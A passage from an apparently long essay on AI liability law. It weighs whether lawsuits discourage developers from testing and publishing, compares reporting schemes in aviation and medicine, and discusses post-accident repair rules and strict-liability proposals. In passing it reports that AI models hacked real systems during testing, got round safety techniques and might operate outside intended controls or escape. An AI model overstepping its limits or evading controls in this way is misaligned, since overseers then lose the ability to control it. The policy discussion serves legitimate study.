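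Some of Anthropic's sentences avoid this problem. According to Nolan, the company states as a present fact that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that attackers have used AI in major cyberattacks. Its statement that misaligned behaviour in internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls" is riskier, because by October Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. If the filing describes those incidents elsewhere, investors have little to complain about, and the earlier public disclosure also helps Anthropic. But a company that had kept such incidents secret could not safely make the same statement.

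### Whether liability makes companies look away

The best argument for protecting publication is that companies will otherwise avoid learning about dangers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks.

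In a hypothetical case, a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that the developer can't afford to fix. If it does, there is a 10% chance that someone will be hurt, and the finding would then add $300 million to the damages. On average, running the test would therefore add $3 million in damages to its $1 million cost, so the developer saves money by not testing.

But if a developer can fix the danger it finds, a safeguard makes injury less likely and gives the developer a better defence if injury happens anyway. Liability then falls mainly on developers that find a danger and do nothing about it, which is the purpose of negligence law. Ramakrishnan's worry is therefore most serious when a fix is very expensive or nobody knows how to make one, as is the case for many dangers in frontier AI.

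Fear of liability is a stronger reason to avoid testing than to avoid publishing, because plaintiffs can often obtain private results through the courts. A developer would gain more by never running the test, or by telling staff not to write anything down, than by keeping the results private. A law that rewards publication does little to discourage either practice.

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to remain the main basis for lawsuits, and does not conclude that developers need a liability shield. He wants courts to let more cases reach a jury when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. He doubts that any change in liability rules can solve the problem of companies avoiding knowledge of risks, so he also wants a government body or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating those risks properly.

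Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that good safety records reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records could lower liability and make insurance easier to get. They add that strict documentation rules have not stifled innovation in aviation. But the nuclear research reports only what experts expected, and good records mostly help a company that has good safety practices to record. They are less likely to help a developer that has documented an alarming finding and has no safeguard against it.

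There is little sign so far that lawsuits have stopped publication. OpenAI published its long technical report on the Hugging Face attack when lawsuits were an obvious possibility, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later let in outside evaluators. But nobody outside the companies can count the tests they decided not to run, so this evidence covers only the visible part of the problem.

### How aviation and medicine protect reports

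On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Because the FAA also punishes pilots, it handed the scheme to NASA in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has a clean recent record. These protections don't cover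 crimes or accidents, and they don't stop an injured passenger from suing the airline.

Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's final crash reports in lawsuits for damages. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual reports, along with wreckage, maintenance records and witnesses.

American hospitals have had a similar arrangement since 2005. A hospital trying to learn from its errors can send analyses of them to a patient safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain those analyses. The patient can still obtain the original medical records and call doctors as witnesses.

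These schemes are decent evidence that people report more when they trust whoever receives the report. NASA now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year. But there is no comparable group of pilots without protection, so nobody can tell how many of those reports would not have been made without it.

In 2001, without a legal shield for disclosure, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and that claims took less time to resolve. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole decline. But the results count against the idea that admitting mistakes must lead to more lawsuits. Unlike developers who publish a system card, the hospitals were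 also offering money.

The aviation and medical schemes restrict the use of certain reports but let injured people sue with other evidence. SB 3444 would have done nearly the reverse, letting families use every published report but blocking their negligence claims.

AI developers might be more willing to report near misses, such as an escape that harmed nobody, under a confidential scheme that prevented the reports from being used against them. This scheme would be harder to make anonymous than the pilots' scheme, because there are only a few frontier developers and an expert could often guess which one had sent a report. Protecting system cards in the same way would be much less reasonable. Companies publish them partly to win customers, and a person injured by a danger described in a system card would be unable to use it against the company, even though everyone else could quote it.

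### Repairs made after an accident

The rule that kept OpenAI's July repairs from being used to prove negligence has a similar purpose. The federal version, Rule 407, protects repairs much more than the knowledge behind them. If a company denies that a safeguard was feasible, a plaintiff may be able to show that the company later installed it. Most federal courts also allow evidence of a company's investigation after an accident, because an investigation is not itself a repair.

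Judges and rule-makers have disagreed about whether companies need this encouragement. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's rule to a strict liability claim over a defective vehicle. The court reasoned that a mass producer would fix a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it alone would lead to more injuries and lawsuits. Federal rule-makers took the opposite view in 1997, when they extended Rule 407 to product defects.

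A narrower protection for AI developers could be based on this rule. If a developer published a finding and promptly added a reasonable safeguard, a court could refuse to treat the finding as proof of carelessness in a later suit. The developer in the virus example would not be protected, because it added no safeguard. The parties would still argue about which safeguards were reasonable, but courts have to decide that in a negligence case anyway.

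### Strict liability

The Future of Life Institute proposes a rule under which neither publication nor care would be a defence. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from July that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A plaintiff would have to show that the AI model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective.

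The bill would apply if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused at least $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. These thresholds partly match SB 3444's, but the bill would have the opposite effect. In the virus example, the developer would have to compensate all 150 families even if it had built the best filter in the industry. It could not transfer the cost to its customers by contract, and victims could sue it directly.

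*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares AI with blasting, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when the workers take every precaution. Courts have long called such activities ultrahazardous, or abnormally dangerous, and made whoever carries them out pay for the resulting harm. Under this rule, juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in cutting-edge AI research. The Future of Life Institute adds that victims can hardly prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a laboratory they can't access.

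Strict liability would also weaken developers' incentive to avoid learning about dangers. If a developer must pay whether or not it knew about a danger, finding it early is mostly an advantage. Some of the incentive would remain, because a test result could still help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill would leave negligence claims in place. For models whose weights a developer has released, the bill would cover only "reasonably foreseeable" harm in the following five years, so a published warning would help the plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable.

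Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage, and might not extend it to stolen data. Courts also tend to exclude activities in common use, which is one reason drivers are not strictly liable for every accident. That exclusion might apply to AI, which more than a billion people use, although only a few companies train frontier models. A statute could settle both points, but the July attack on Hugging Face would probably have been too small for the Institute's bill to cover.

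Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it takes better account of benefits that a developer can't charge for. Suppose a model helps researchers create a vaccine that saves thousands of people, and also helps a criminal make a weapon. Under strict liability, the developer earns a small fee from the researchers but must pay for all the harm the criminal causes with the weapon, so it might withhold a model that would do much more good than harm. This objection to strict liability is serious, but it is weaker when a cheap safeguard could have blocked the criminal without hindering the researchers.

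The bill's thresholds could cause trouble too, because they would measure harm "per event or over any 12-month period". If a court can add up unrelated deaths, a developer with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 deaths in a year without anything most people would call a catastrophe. The rule on released weights might also discourage companies from publishing open models, which defenders sometimes need, as Hugging Face did in July.

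The hardest problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $900 billion contributed to a pandemic that cost $9 trillion, most victims would go uncompensated, and the developer would have had reason to worry about only a tenth of the damage. Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a developer would pay for some of the larger risk while it still had money.

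Japan's experience with nuclear power is discouraging because unlimited liability did not make Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, act on its own finding. Japanese law already made nuclear operators liable without limit, whether or not they were careless. In 2008 Tepco's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, but managers asked for more study and built no new sea defences. After a tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011, the government had to help pay the compensation.

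In 1957, the United States adopted a compromise on liability for nuclear reactors. Operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the law caps their total liability, now at about $16 billion. Each reactor also needs a federal licence. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping payments does not limit the damage an accident can cause. Anthropic's warning about insurers suggests that a similar scheme for AI would probably cover only part of the damage from a catastrophe, but an insurer required to cover even that part would want to see a developer's test results before setting a price.
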